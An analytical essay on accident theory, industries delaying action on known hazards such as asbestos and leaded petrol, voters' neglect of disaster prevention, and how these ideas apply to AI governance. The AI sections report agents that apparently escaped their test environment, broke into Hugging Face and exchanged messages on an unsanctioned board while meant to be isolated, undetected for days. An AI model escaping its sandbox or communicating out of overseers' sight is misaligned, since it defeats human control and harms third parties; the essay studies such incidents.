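Downer, a sociologist of technology, proposed another kind of unforeseeable accident, one that can happen without an unlucky combination of faults. On 28 April 1988 Aloha Airlines flight 243, a Boeing 737, was at 24,000 feet over Hawaii when an 18-foot section of its fuselage tore away. A flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the plane.

Boeing had expected the metal skin to crack with age and had designed for it. Tear straps divided the skin into ten-inch panels, so that a crack was meant to open a single panel like a flap and let the air out safely. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches. Engineers believed the tiny fatigue cracks that form around rivets would grow too slowly to reach that length between inspections. In a test, Boeing had pressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number in its design life, and no major cracks appeared.

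But the test fuselage was new and dry, with its metal sheets properly glued together. The Aloha aircraft dated from 1969 and had spent years in warm, salty air. Its sheets had not bonded well, so salt water crept between them and corroded the metal. Small cracks formed along a row of rivets and then suddenly joined into one that ran past the tear straps. Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one caused by a technological assumption that proves wrong even though people had good reasons to hold it. More testing cannot rule out such accidents, because every test omits something, and engineers decide what to omit by using the theory they are trying to test.

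Engineers learn things from these accidents that they do not learn from Perrow's. They learned nothing new about valves from the one that stuck at Three Mile Island, and Downer thinks the same combination of faults would be unlikely to recur in thousands of years. But a false belief about metal affects every aircraft of the type, so the accident will probably happen again unless somebody corrects the belief. In 1954 a de Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner, crashed into the sea, and investigators could not work out why. Four months later another crashed from the same cause, and they traced the cracks to the corners of the square windows. After Aloha, engineers changed their understanding of how fatigue cracks spread and how to inspect for them.

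Downer draws the contrast a little too sharply, because much of the Three Mile Island sequence had already happened at Davis-Besse. Operators at both plants acted on the mistaken belief that a full pressuriser meant the core had enough water. So by Downer's own test, Three Mile Island was partly an epistemic accident, and the industry could have learned from the earlier event.

The Aloha case is also open to dispute. Official investigators blamed the airline's maintenance, but the airline replied that it had followed the rules. The industry already knew that some early 737s had bonding faults that led to cracks, but not how fast the cracks could join up. Downer says his argument doesn't depend on the case, because if even the best knowledge is uncertain, some accidents must come from reasonable mistakes. That is hard to deny, but we can't infer from it how many accidents do.

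### The dispute over reliable organisations

A group of researchers centred on the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that do dangerous work with few serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and called them high-reliability organisations. They attributed these good records to agreement that safety comes first, learning from near misses, redundancy, and a culture that lets people on the spot make decisions within a central framework. If they are right, good organisation can prevent accidents that Perrow thought inevitable.

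Dulac and colleagues, who work on systems safety, reply that these organisations are not the kind Perrow had in mind. Air traffic control is safe because its designers loosened the coupling, dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or send the plane elsewhere. The Berkeley researchers themselves wrote that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", which could hardly be true of an interactively complex system. If anything, then, the organisations' safety records seem to support Perrow.

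But Dulac and colleagues also think that Perrow gave up too soon, because he treated redundancy as the only engineering solution. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material, simplify a design or loosen its coupling. They don't need to predict every accident to limit the harm, since lifeboats, for example, are useful whatever sinks the ship.

Other critics argue that the famous disasters could have been foreseen. Kroll and colleagues call the opposite view a common misconception and argue that the hazards were well known but that organisations left them unaddressed for social, political and economic reasons. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military software, gives an example. In 1991 an American Patriot missile battery failed to stop an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. The system lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart.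 Specialists knew this and had written a fix, but they didn't expect anyone to run the system for that long, so the fix was not a priority.

Kroll and colleagues agree with Perrow more than they appear to. They cite him for the point that parts can all work correctly and still produce a disaster together. Their example is Chernobyl, which Perrow did not call a normal accident.

A warning in the files doesn't settle which reading is right, because inquiries don't count the warnings that no accident followed. We would need to know whether anything at the time distinguished this warning from those. A record of somebody rejecting a specific, affordable fix would favour Kroll and colleagues. Evidence that competent people had examined the question and that their tests had supported the false belief would favour Downer. Testing Perrow's theory requires comparing systems. If he is right, well-run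 plants should still have serious accidents, new kinds of accident should keep appearing as engineers fix the old ones, and accidents should become rarer when designers loosen the coupling, even if management stays the same. Such comparisons are hard to make because serious accidents are so rare.

### Applying the theories to AI

Downer's idea seems to fit AI models better than Perrow's does. A model develops its behaviour through training on data, not from rules written by engineers, and nobody can derive from its design what it will do in a new situation. Companies therefore depend on tests, which do not cover everything, and they have little past experience to draw on.

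The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's escaped agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, shows how hard it can be to classify an accident. A columnist and former software developer writes in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Prepare ordinary workers for how AI will change their careers* (2026) that the assumption that a program under test stays inside the environment its developers built for it had failed. The columnist finds many doom scenarios unpersuasive but was disturbed by this failure. Silicon Prairies' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* compares the break-in to the Morris worm and argues that we should expect, and even welcome, such incidents as computer systems become more complicated.

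AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* disputes this reading, concluding that known methods of control would have prevented the break-in. That would make it more like the Patriot failure than Aloha. I find this more convincing for the July 2026 break-in, but the essay also warns that controlling more capable agents will take new research, so negligence may be a weaker explanation for later incidents.

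One detail does fit Perrow's account. AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One* reports that 1,206 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board, which is interaction outside the intended sequence. But unlike the valves at Three Mile Island, which failed in an unlucky combination by chance, agents try one route after another to complete a task, so they are much more likely to hit on a rare combination of weaknesses.

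Researchers had written about interacting agents before this. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how one agent can pass on an error that the next accepts as valid, especially if they hand over work in ordinary language and lose track of the overall goal. SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which three agents respond to a slow database at 2:17 a.m. One adds capacity, another removes what looks like excess capacity and a third redirects traffic. The database is down by 2:19, although each agent does its job correctly.

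That example is hypothetical, as is much of the evidence in this field. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) also relies on scenarios. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports little data on real failures, but gives reasons to expect a real failure soon.

AI is tightly coupled where agents act on live systems faster than people can follow, but not where a chatbot gives advice that somebody has time to think about. Even the Hugging Face attack left time to intervene, since it ran from 11 to 13 July, although according to AND Magazine, OpenAI did not detect it until 19 July.

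Military Times' *The military’s fabled ‘human in the loop’ for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that requiring a person to approve each action would put slack back into a system. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from 1982, stopped so often with meaningless error messages that operators got used to pressing a key to continue. Six patients received overdoses and three died. The commentary accepts that AI's unpredictability is new in such high-stakes settings, but argues that the larger systems around it fail in ways engineers already understand.

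Perrow also noticed that nuclear plants were tightly coupled inside but only loosely connected to each other, which kept trouble from spreading between plants but also muffled warnings. Warnings are similarly muffled between AI companies, but their products are less separate, because many businesses build on the same few models and a fault in one model could affect all of them at once. Kroll and colleagues cite an example of this problem in ordinary software, a faulty 2024 update to a widely used security program that crashed computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets.

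## The view that those who profit from a hazard delay action

Kroll and colleagues complain that organisations knew about hazards and left them alone, partly for economic reasons. Historians of pollution and industrial disease have made a similar complaint for decades. In their view, the people in charge often understand a warning but delay, because acting on it would cost them money, while most of the harm falls on other people and may take years to appear. Turner's managers misread the danger and needed better information, but a firm that understands a danger and profits from it needs a law, a lawsuit or a cheaper substitute.

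The best-known collection of such cases is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). Its editors chose 14 hazards understood well enough by then to judge how governments had handled them. They asked each author when the first credible scientific warning came, what regulators and others did about it, what the costs and benefits were and how they were distributed, and what others could learn. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, officials faced real scientific uncertainty or a surprise in some cases and ignored clear evidence in others. The agency published a second volume in 2013 with 20 case studies, including mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan, climate change and nanotechnology (IISD, 2013).

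### Asbestos

Companies began mining asbestos at Thetford in Canada in 1879. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, date the first warning to 1898, when Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that the dust was injuring workers' lungs. A government doctor had examined the dust under a microscope and seen sharp, glass-like particles. Women inspectors reported much the same in 1909 and 1910. These reports circulated widely among politicians and officials, and although nobody refuted them, they led to no action.

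In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government inquiry about a 33-year-old asbestos worker with diseased lungs who claimed to be the only survivor of ten people in his workroom. Murray added that factories were now reportedly taking considerable trouble to keep the dust down. The inquiry did not list asbestos as a cause of industrial disease, and nobody checked the worker's claim about the other nine. That year a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos mills.

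British officials looked at asbestos again in 1912 and 1917 and decided that there was too little evidence to do more. Yet by 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. The insurers probably had no better evidence than the officials, but they would have had to pay out when workers died.

Britain began regulating asbestos in 1931, after a government study found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66 per cent of workers with at least twenty years in the industry. The rules covered only parts of manufacturing and left out the people who installed asbestos, who were at greater risk. The authorities brought only two prosecutions under the rules in 37 years. In 1953 Turner Brothers, a large manufacturer, asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to study its workers in Rochdale. He found that those exposed for twenty years or more had ten times the expected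 risk of lung cancer. The company's directors tried to suppress the finding, but Doll published it in 1955.

In 1960, researchers in South Africa reported 47 cases of mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. All but two of the victims had earlier contact with asbestos, some from playing on mine waste as children. A few months of exposure seemed to be enough to cause the cancer, which appeared about forty years later on average. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma. Turner Brothers' profits peaked in 1965 at almost £9 million.

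Britain tightened its rules in the 1980s, after a television documentary about Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old who developed mesothelioma after working for a few months at an asbestos plant in Yorkshire. France banned asbestos in 1997, and Britain adopted a ban in 1998, a century after Deane's report. Canada challenged the French ban at the World Trade Organization and lost. By then researchers expected past exposure to kill between 250,000 and 400,000 people in the European Union over the next 35 years. A Dutch study commissioned by Greenpeace estimated that a ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared the Netherlands 34,000 victims.

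### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors wanted a fuel additive to prevent knock, the premature ignition of petrol in a powerful engine. Its chief chemist, Thomas Midgley, found that tetraethyl lead worked. Alcohol also worked, and Midgley had praised it in 1921, but Needleman and Gee argue in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that alcohol promised much less profit. General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil set up the Ethyl Corporation to make the lead additive, and kept the word "lead" out of the company's name and sales literature.

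In 1922 a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust from leaded gasoline would probably hang in the air of busy streets. The Surgeon General asked General Motors whether it had considered this. Thomas Midgley, a GM engineer, replied that the company had considered the question very seriously but had no experimental data. Two years later, workers making the lead additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate. Five died and another 35 had severe symptoms.

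In May 1925 the Surgeon General held a conference on leaded petrol that lasted less than seven hours. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. Industry speakers answered that nobody had shown any harm to the public, and Ethyl's president called the additive an "apparent gift of God". A committee of scientists then spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban but warned that longer exposure might be harmful and urged the government to pay for further research. The government did not, and for the next forty years all research on the additive came from Ethyl and General Motors.

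Robert Kehoe, who ran a laboratory that the companies had founded, compared workers who handled the additive with others in the same plant. He found lead in both groups and inferred that lead in the body was natural and could do little harm. Critics objected that the second group had probably breathed the same fumes, so the comparison could not reveal any harm that both had suffered. Kehoe eventually accepted this and tested villagers in a remote part of Mexico, but he found lead in them too and drew the same conclusion. In 1965 Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had learned to keep stray lead out of his samples while working out the age of the Earth, showed that modern people carried hundreds of times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors, which meant that the Mexican villagers had been contaminated too. By Patterson's account, people from Ethyl tried to buy him off with research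 money. He refused, and soon lost his contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

General Motors, once the most powerful backer of leaded petrol, stopped supporting it because lead ruins the platinum in catalytic converters. The company had sold Ethyl in 1962, and after the Clean Air Act of 1970 it needed the converters to clean its cars' exhaust. In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency ordered a gradual cut in lead. Ethyl and DuPont sued, but in 1976 an appeal court upheld the order. Between 1976 and 1980 the amount of lead going into American petrol halved, and the lead in the average American's blood fell by 37 per cent. Most of Europe followed over the next three decades. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

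### Manufactured doubt

Two American books made these methods widely known. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway follow a small group of scientists who helped defend tobacco and later disputed the evidence on acid rain, the ozone hole and climate change. The epidemiologist David Michaels took the title of *Doubt Is Their Product* (2008) from a tobacco company's memo. The tactic works because a product usually stays on sale while experts argue about its safety, so a firm only has to keep the question open, not prove the product safe.

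A company can keep the question open by paying for the research. Its involvement doesn't make a finding false, and Turner Brothers asked for the study that established its workers' cancer risk. But hardly anyone outside the lead industry was researching lead, so nobody successfully challenged Kehoe's claim that ordinary levels of it were natural and harmless until Patterson did in 1965.

Another way to delay action is to demand proof of harm, which works particularly well when a disease takes decades to appear. When workers fall ill after thirty years, the factory has usually become less dusty, so the company can blame the old conditions and call the present ones safe. Finding out whether that is true takes another thirty years. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna", and they trace the argument back to Murray's evidence in 1906.

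Firms also attacked their critics. Henderson lost a contract with Standard Oil after he called for unbiased research on lead. An asbestos industry representative described Irving Selikoff, an American doctor who found disease among insulation workers, as a "disturbing sore thumb". Firms also exaggerated the drawbacks of remedies. In 1973 the regulator estimated that taking lead out of petrol would require an extra 30,000 barrels of oil a day, while an industry advertisement in *The New York Times* put the figure at a million.

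None of this proves what the people involved believed. The most direct evidence of motive is Herbert Needleman's account of a dinner with a DuPont employee. After a good deal of wine, the man said DuPont's economists expected petrol sales to level off, so the company would not spend $100 million developing a safer additive. Needleman inferred that the whole scientific argument had been "merely a shadow play". But this is one man's memory of a conversation, and Needleman had spent years fighting the industry over his research on lead and children's intelligence.

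### Fressoz and Beck

Michaels describes firms that corrupted a system meant to protect people. The French historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz makes the stronger claim, in *Happy Apocalypse*, that the system itself helped dangerous industries to grow. In his account, people in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries clearly saw the risks of new technology and objected to them. Safety standards, compensation and expert bodies helped governments and manufacturers to override these objections, so that a neighbour who might once have had a factory closed could now only ask for money.

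Some of the history of asbestos and lead fits this view well. When Britain introduced a limit on asbestos dust in 1969, one researcher calculated that a tenth of the workers exposed at that level would still get asbestosis. Turner Brothers paid £1 a week to widows of men with the disease. In 1926 Ethyl quickly agreed to a recommended limit on lead in petrol, which relieved the government of pressure to write the regulations its committee had asked for. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Ethyl's competitors to stop criticising leaded petrol as unsafe. But Fressoz's thesis is hard to assess, because the same standard can keep a factory open and save lives inside it, and the records rarely show which effect was larger.

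The German sociologist Ulrich Beck used the phrase "organised irresponsibility" for hazards with so many contributors that the law cannot hold any of them responsible. Children took in lead from paint, pipes and food tins as well as exhaust fumes. In court, Ethyl and DuPont argued that lead in the air had not poisoned anyone. The appeal judges dealt with this by allowing the regulator to consider all the sources together.

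### Real benefits and real uncertainty

Some of the delay was in good faith. Asbestos insulated boilers and improved brakes, and by one 1919 estimate it could have prevented 95 per cent of 2,216 deaths in theatre fires. *The Lancet*, which had no financial interest in asbestos, argued in 1967 that the material could save more lives than it could possibly endanger. Smoking also made the evidence that asbestos caused cancer harder to interpret. A later study found that asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by five, smoking alone by ten, and the two together by more than fifty. The alternative to lead in petrol had drawbacks too. Midgley thought that alcohol from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon, an estimate that Needleman and Gee's chapter mentions but gives little weight.

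These points explain the early decades better than the later ones. By the mid-1960s most experts agreed that asbestos caused mesothelioma, and by the 1970s substitutes existed for most of its uses. The substitutes spread slowly, partly because asbestos cartels obstructed them and partly because the price of asbestos did not include the cost of the disease. Pressure against change came from workers who wanted to keep their jobs as well as from shareholders.

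Officials have also acted on weaker evidence when acting would do little harm. In 1854 the doctor John Snow suspected that water from a pump in Broad Street, London, was spreading cholera. Most medical experts rejected his theory, but the authorities removed the pump's handle a day after he recommended it. If Snow had been wrong, removing the handle would have inconvenienced some people but done little other harm.

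The selection of cases is a more serious problem. All fourteen cases in the 2001 volume are hazards that governments had once thought harmless. The editors looked for examples of needless precaution and invited people from industry to submit some, but found none they considered suitable. The European Environment Agency included a study of false alarms in the second volume. Most of the authors had also taken part in the events they described. Greenberg had helped set up the first register of asbestos mesotheliomas, and Gee had advised trade unions on health and safety.

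The agency disclosed all this, and such involvement doesn't make the dates wrong. But a collection of late responses cannot show how often governments respond late. The 2001 volume itself lists some quick responses. In 1977, for example, the United States banned chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer, from aerosol cans, although profit was at stake there too.

### AI companies and the rules

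AI companies have the same kind of interest in delay, since rules can cost them money while much of the harm from an accident would fall on others. Some have fought regulation openly. In 2025 large technology companies lobbied for a ten-year ban on state AI laws in the United States. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a budget bill. The next month, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among those backing Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation. These efforts show that part of the industry wants to limit regulation, but they are weaker evidence that lobbying works. The companies lost the Senate vote, although President Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025.

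Anthropic has instead lobbied for regulation. Its chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) that the company has long argued for compulsory risk assessments. He proposes a law that would also require testing and auditing, place outside evaluators inside companies and limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves.

The view that those who profit from a hazard delay action does not fit AI companies well. Ethyl's president assured the public that leaded petrol was a blessing, whereas people who run AI companies warn that their own products could cause a catastrophe. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of these companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI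 and Anthropic welcomed the letter, while Meta declined to comment.

Despite that headline, the signatories asked the US government only to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* adds that two nonprofits helped organise the letter and that the signatories disagreed among themselves. Danny Sawyer of Google, for example, thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

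In September the warning became more specific. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He set out three steps: outside evaluators with the access of an employee, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination between governments, including authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself to the first and made the others depend on other people. (The voluntary White House accord of that month recommended similar evaluators.)

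### Alarm, regulation or publicity

The most generous reading is that the alarm is sincere and competition prevents anyone from acting on it. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, takes the letter as proof that many employees are terrified of what automated research may bring. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms*, wrote that companies and countries each have an interest in accelerating even if humanity does not. But signers risked little, at least at the two companies that welcomed the letter, so a safety researcher who resigns and gives up pay provides stronger evidence of alarm.

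Competition can block a slowdown in two ways, which call for different remedies. Suppose two companies would both rather slow down together than race. If each would still prefer to race when the other slows, only a penalty will stop them from racing. But if each would slow down once it was sure the other had, reliable inspection may be enough. Amodei's evaluators would solve the second problem, but his call for a law suggests he doesn't count on companies to slow down just because they know their rivals have.

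Others see the proposal as an attempt to shape regulation. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of trying to capture its regulators, or bend rules to suit itself. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China through "regulatory monopolies". The criticism has some merit, because a common limit on the pace of development would tend to keep the leading companies ahead. Amodei promises that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage or the American lead, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he also supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

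But a firm can want a rule for both honest and selfish reasons. Needleman and Gee give the example of Josiah Wedgwood, a British pottery manufacturer who wanted the government to extend the Factories Act of 1833 to potteries. Lead poisoning in his factories troubled him. He also resented competition from less scrupulous employers, but this self-interest was no reason to reject the rule. Other manufacturers opposed the extension, and legal controls on lead in potteries came only in 1867.

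Cynics treat the warnings as publicity, since saying that a product might take over the world implies that it is powerful. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his September essay, and Alberto lists "marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the interpretations in circulation. Quartz had already called an earlier essay of his a "positioning statement". Anthropic also mentions existential dangers in its prospectus, according to Mint, but companies have legal reasons to list risks there. Publicity is the weakest of the three as a full explanation, because it doesn't explain why employees of Google and Meta, which sold shares to the public long ago, signed the same letter, or why a company would ask for legal limits on the research it expects to rely on.

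Sacrifices by companies would be better evidence that they are sincere than their written statements. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its principles, but this is his own account. Letting evaluators in risks embarrassing the company but does not in itself slow its research. The view that companies are sincere would be much more convincing if one of them held back a profitable model while its rivals released theirs.

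### Competition between countries

Companies can at least ask their government to restrain them all, but no government can restrain all countries. Amodei rejects stopping AI development partly because authoritarian states might then build it first, and Alberto reports that Trump refused a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The GW Regulatory Studies Center describes an earlier failure of this kind. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. The American and Soviet governments both knew what the weapon could do, but the Soviet Union rejected the conditions and had its own bomb by 1949. Effective treaties took another two decades.

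Rivals can pose a real danger, but that danger is also a convenient argument for anyone who doesn't want to stop. In 1925 Emery Hayhurst, a health official who was secretly a paid consultant to Ethyl, privately agreed that lead had no place in the human body. He still supported leaded petrol, because he feared that such strict standards would hold back progress "if we are to survive among the nations". At the time, about two dozen other industrial countries routinely used alternatives, mostly petrol blended with alcohol.

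A columnist in Mint rejects the claim that someone else, probably China, will build these AI systems if Silicon Valley does not. Alberto doubts the claim for a more practical reason. He thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the American lead. If he is right, American companies could slow down for a while without being overtaken, and competition with China would excuse them only for refusing a longer slowdown.

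## The view that voters and governments neglect prevention

Governments often prepare badly for hurricanes and influenza too, even though nobody makes the kind of money from them that Ethyl made from leaded petrol. Some political scientists and psychologists blame this on elections and the way people think about rare events.

Suppose a mayor raises taxes to strengthen a flood wall. Residents pay immediately. If no flood comes for ten years, the money looks wasted, and if one comes and the wall holds, residents see no damage. A mayor who doesn't strengthen the wall and hands out cheques after a flood gets credit for helping people. An official who wants to win the next election therefore has a reason to neglect the wall, even if he understands the danger and has no financial interest in ignoring it.

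### What American voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this on the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They sorted federal programmes into relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. They then compared each county's results across elections, allowing for the national swing, to see whether the president's party did better when spending there had risen in the previous three years.

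Raising relief from $1 to $10 a head gave the president's party about 0.77 percentage points more of a county's vote, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Only payments to individuals had this effect. Relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, won no detectable votes, and neither did spending on preparedness.

Federal spending followed the same pattern. Between 1985 and 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Relief spending rose from $5 per person in the three years before the 1988 election to $68 before the 2004 election, while preparedness spending fell from $1.41 to $0.53 per person, excluding firefighting grants that mostly concerned terrorism.

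Healy and Malhotra estimated the value of preparedness by looking at how much less damage counties suffered after spending more on it. A 1 per cent increase in spending over two election cycles was associated with 0.105 per cent less damage in the next cycle. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so this would save about $49 million for an extra $6.7 million spent, or $7.37 per dollar. Flood defences last longer than one cycle, so Healy and Malhotra also counted later savings, after allowing for 4 per cent interest and 6 per cent wear a year. This brought the estimated total saving to about $15 per dollar.

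The often-repeated $15 figure is very uncertain, since the margin of error in the original results allows anything from about $3 to $27. It is also an average, and the next project a government could fund is probably less urgent than those it has already chosen. *Ancestry, Diversity, and Investment in Hazard Mitigation* (2021) cites studies of American federal programmes that found savings of between $1.15 and $7 per dollar spent. Some individual projects did much worse. One system of sand dunes cost $261 million and saved the government $46 million after Hurricane Sandy, although this leaves out private losses. Prevention probably saves more than it costs on average, but voters who doubt a particular project may be right.

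Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic in the unusual sense that they seemed unwilling to pay for prevention before a disaster had happened. Short memories do not explain this, because voters did not reward spending in the year before an election more than spending two years earlier. Uncertainty about which president had paid for a project does not explain it either, because voters did not reward even projects that began and ended within one term.

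Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, was an exception in two ways. The government paid more than $94 billion in relief, yet the president's party lost heavily in the next two elections, perhaps because people remembered the chaotic first days. Katrina was also a focusing event that made prevention popular for a while. In 2006, 64 per cent of California's voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood defences, mostly for a valley far from where many of them lived. In New Orleans that year, 30 per cent of residents put repairs to the levees and pumps among their top two priorities. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent named flood protection as their top concern, though the polls asked slightly different questions, so the real fall was probably smaller.

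### What voters say they want

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, object that Healy and Malhotra measured how people voted but not what they wanted. Gilens et al. surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021, explained the difference between prevention and relief, and asked which the government should put first. Prevention was chosen by 69 per cent and relief by 20 per cent. Most Trump voters chose prevention, as did most people with little trust in government.

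People may give the virtuous answer in a survey, so Gilens and colleagues checked in several ways. Before the survey had mentioned either idea, 30 per cent of respondents brought up prevention in their own words, almost as many as brought up relief. In an experiment, respondents judged a governor who had raised spending on prevention or on relief, and had paid for it with higher taxes and cuts elsewhere. Raising prevention spending helped the governor 3.3 times as much as raising relief. They also found eleven state referendums on disaster preparedness put forward by legislatures since 1990. Voters passed nine of them, about the same proportion as for other such referendums. (Some of these came soon after a disaster, when supporters could expect to win.)

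Both studies can be right. The researchers told people in the experiment what the governor had spent. Real voters see relief on the television news but may never hear about prevention work, such as an engineer widening a drain. Healy and Malhotra could not test this explanation because they had no data on news coverage. Politicians may also misjudge the public. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief.

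The two explanations call for different remedies. If voters don't value prevention, its budget needs protection from elections. If they value it but don't hear about it, publicity might be enough. A little evidence supports publicity. In the late 1990s an American federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities up to $1 million each for preparedness and involved local businesses and leaders. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections the Democrats, who ran the programme, did 1.9 points better in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra, who report this, warn that other differences between the counties could explain it.

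### Rare risks and short memories

In *The Ostrich Paradox* (2017), Robert Meyer and Howard Kunreuther of the Wharton School attribute poor preparation for disasters to six habits of mind. According to Wharton's *Ostrich Paradox issue brief* (2023), people forget past disasters too quickly (amnesia) and underestimate how likely future losses are (optimism). When they are unsure whether protection is worth buying, they leave things as they are (inertia). They consider only some of the relevant facts (simplification), copy what other people do (herding), and look only a short way ahead when weighing costs and benefits (myopia). In the Wharton Magazine interview *Why is the book titled The Ostrich Paradox?*, Meyer called excessive optimism the most fundamental of the six.

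A list this long can explain almost any failure after the fact. It is more convincing when researchers measure one of the habits as it happens, and they can use flood insurance to measure amnesia. American home insurance excludes flood damage, so owners decide each year whether to buy separate cover. The federal government sets the price and does not raise it for places that have just flooded. If more people buy insurance after a flood, it is probably because they have become more worried.

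Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked flood insurance purchases through 18 years of large floods. In flooded communities the number of policies per head rose by as much as 9 per cent and then fell steadily, and after nine years he could no longer detect an effect. If another flood came, the same thing happened. Most American communities have decades of flood records, so residents should have learned very little about the risk from one more flood.

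People in communities that had stayed dry also bought more insurance if their local television news covered the flood, but the increase was only about a third as large as in flooded communities. Its size did not depend on whether their own town had a similar history of flooding.

Insurance may decline because people forget the flood, or because those who remember it move away and newcomers replace them. Gallagher found some support for the second explanation, since insurance fell back faster in growing communities.

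People who drop their insurance aren't necessarily making a mistake, because most premiums are 30 to 40 per cent above the expected damage. But insurance protects people from ruin, so it can be worth buying even when it costs more than the average loss. Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke cite estimates that more than two-thirds of American properties exposed to flooding have no insurance. One remedy Gallagher mentions is a contract that lasts several years or renews automatically, so that people stay covered after they stop worrying.

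Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. Having lived through a disaster made no consistent difference to how people divided the money, but more patient people gave more to preparedness. In a separate experiment, information about a flood dam's cost and effectiveness changed how many people supported it. So disasters may frighten people into protecting themselves for a few years without persuading them that public prevention is a good use of money.

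### Pandemics from SARS to Ebola

Government spending on epidemics rises and falls in much the same way, a pattern public health officials call the cycle of panic and neglect. SARS, a disease caused by a coronavirus, spread from southern China in 2002 and killed 774 people before health workers stopped it the next year. Governments agreed new international rules on reporting outbreaks. Researchers began work on vaccines but lost their funding once the disease had vanished. A team in Texas had a vaccine ready for human trials by 2016 but could not find anyone to fund the trials.

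After the 2009 influenza pandemic, French politicians had good reason to conclude that preparing too much would hurt their careers more than preparing too little. The health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, had ordered 94 million doses of vaccine, but the pandemic was milder than officials had feared and most of the doses went unused. Opponents mocked her for years over the waste. By early 2020 France's stock of surgical masks had shrunk from about a billion to little more than a hundred million. The United States handed out much of its national stock of protective masks during the 2009 pandemic and never fully replaced them.

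Ebola killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa between 2014 and 2016. The US Congress approved $5.4 billion in emergency funding, and the White House set up a unit for global health security. The next administration dissolved the unit in 2018 and moved its work to other offices.

### Exercises and the wrong disease

Some governments rehearsed for a pandemic and still did not prepare well. In October 2016 Britain held a three-day exercise called Cygnus, which simulated a severe influenza pandemic. The report concluded that the country's plans and capacity would not cope, and gave particular attention to care for elderly people outside hospitals. The government did not publish the report until October 2020. When Covid-19 arrived, officials had completed fewer than half of the report's 22 recommendations, partly because staff had moved to planning for a no-deal Brexit. But they had drafted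 emergency legislation, which they used for the Coronavirus Act 2020.

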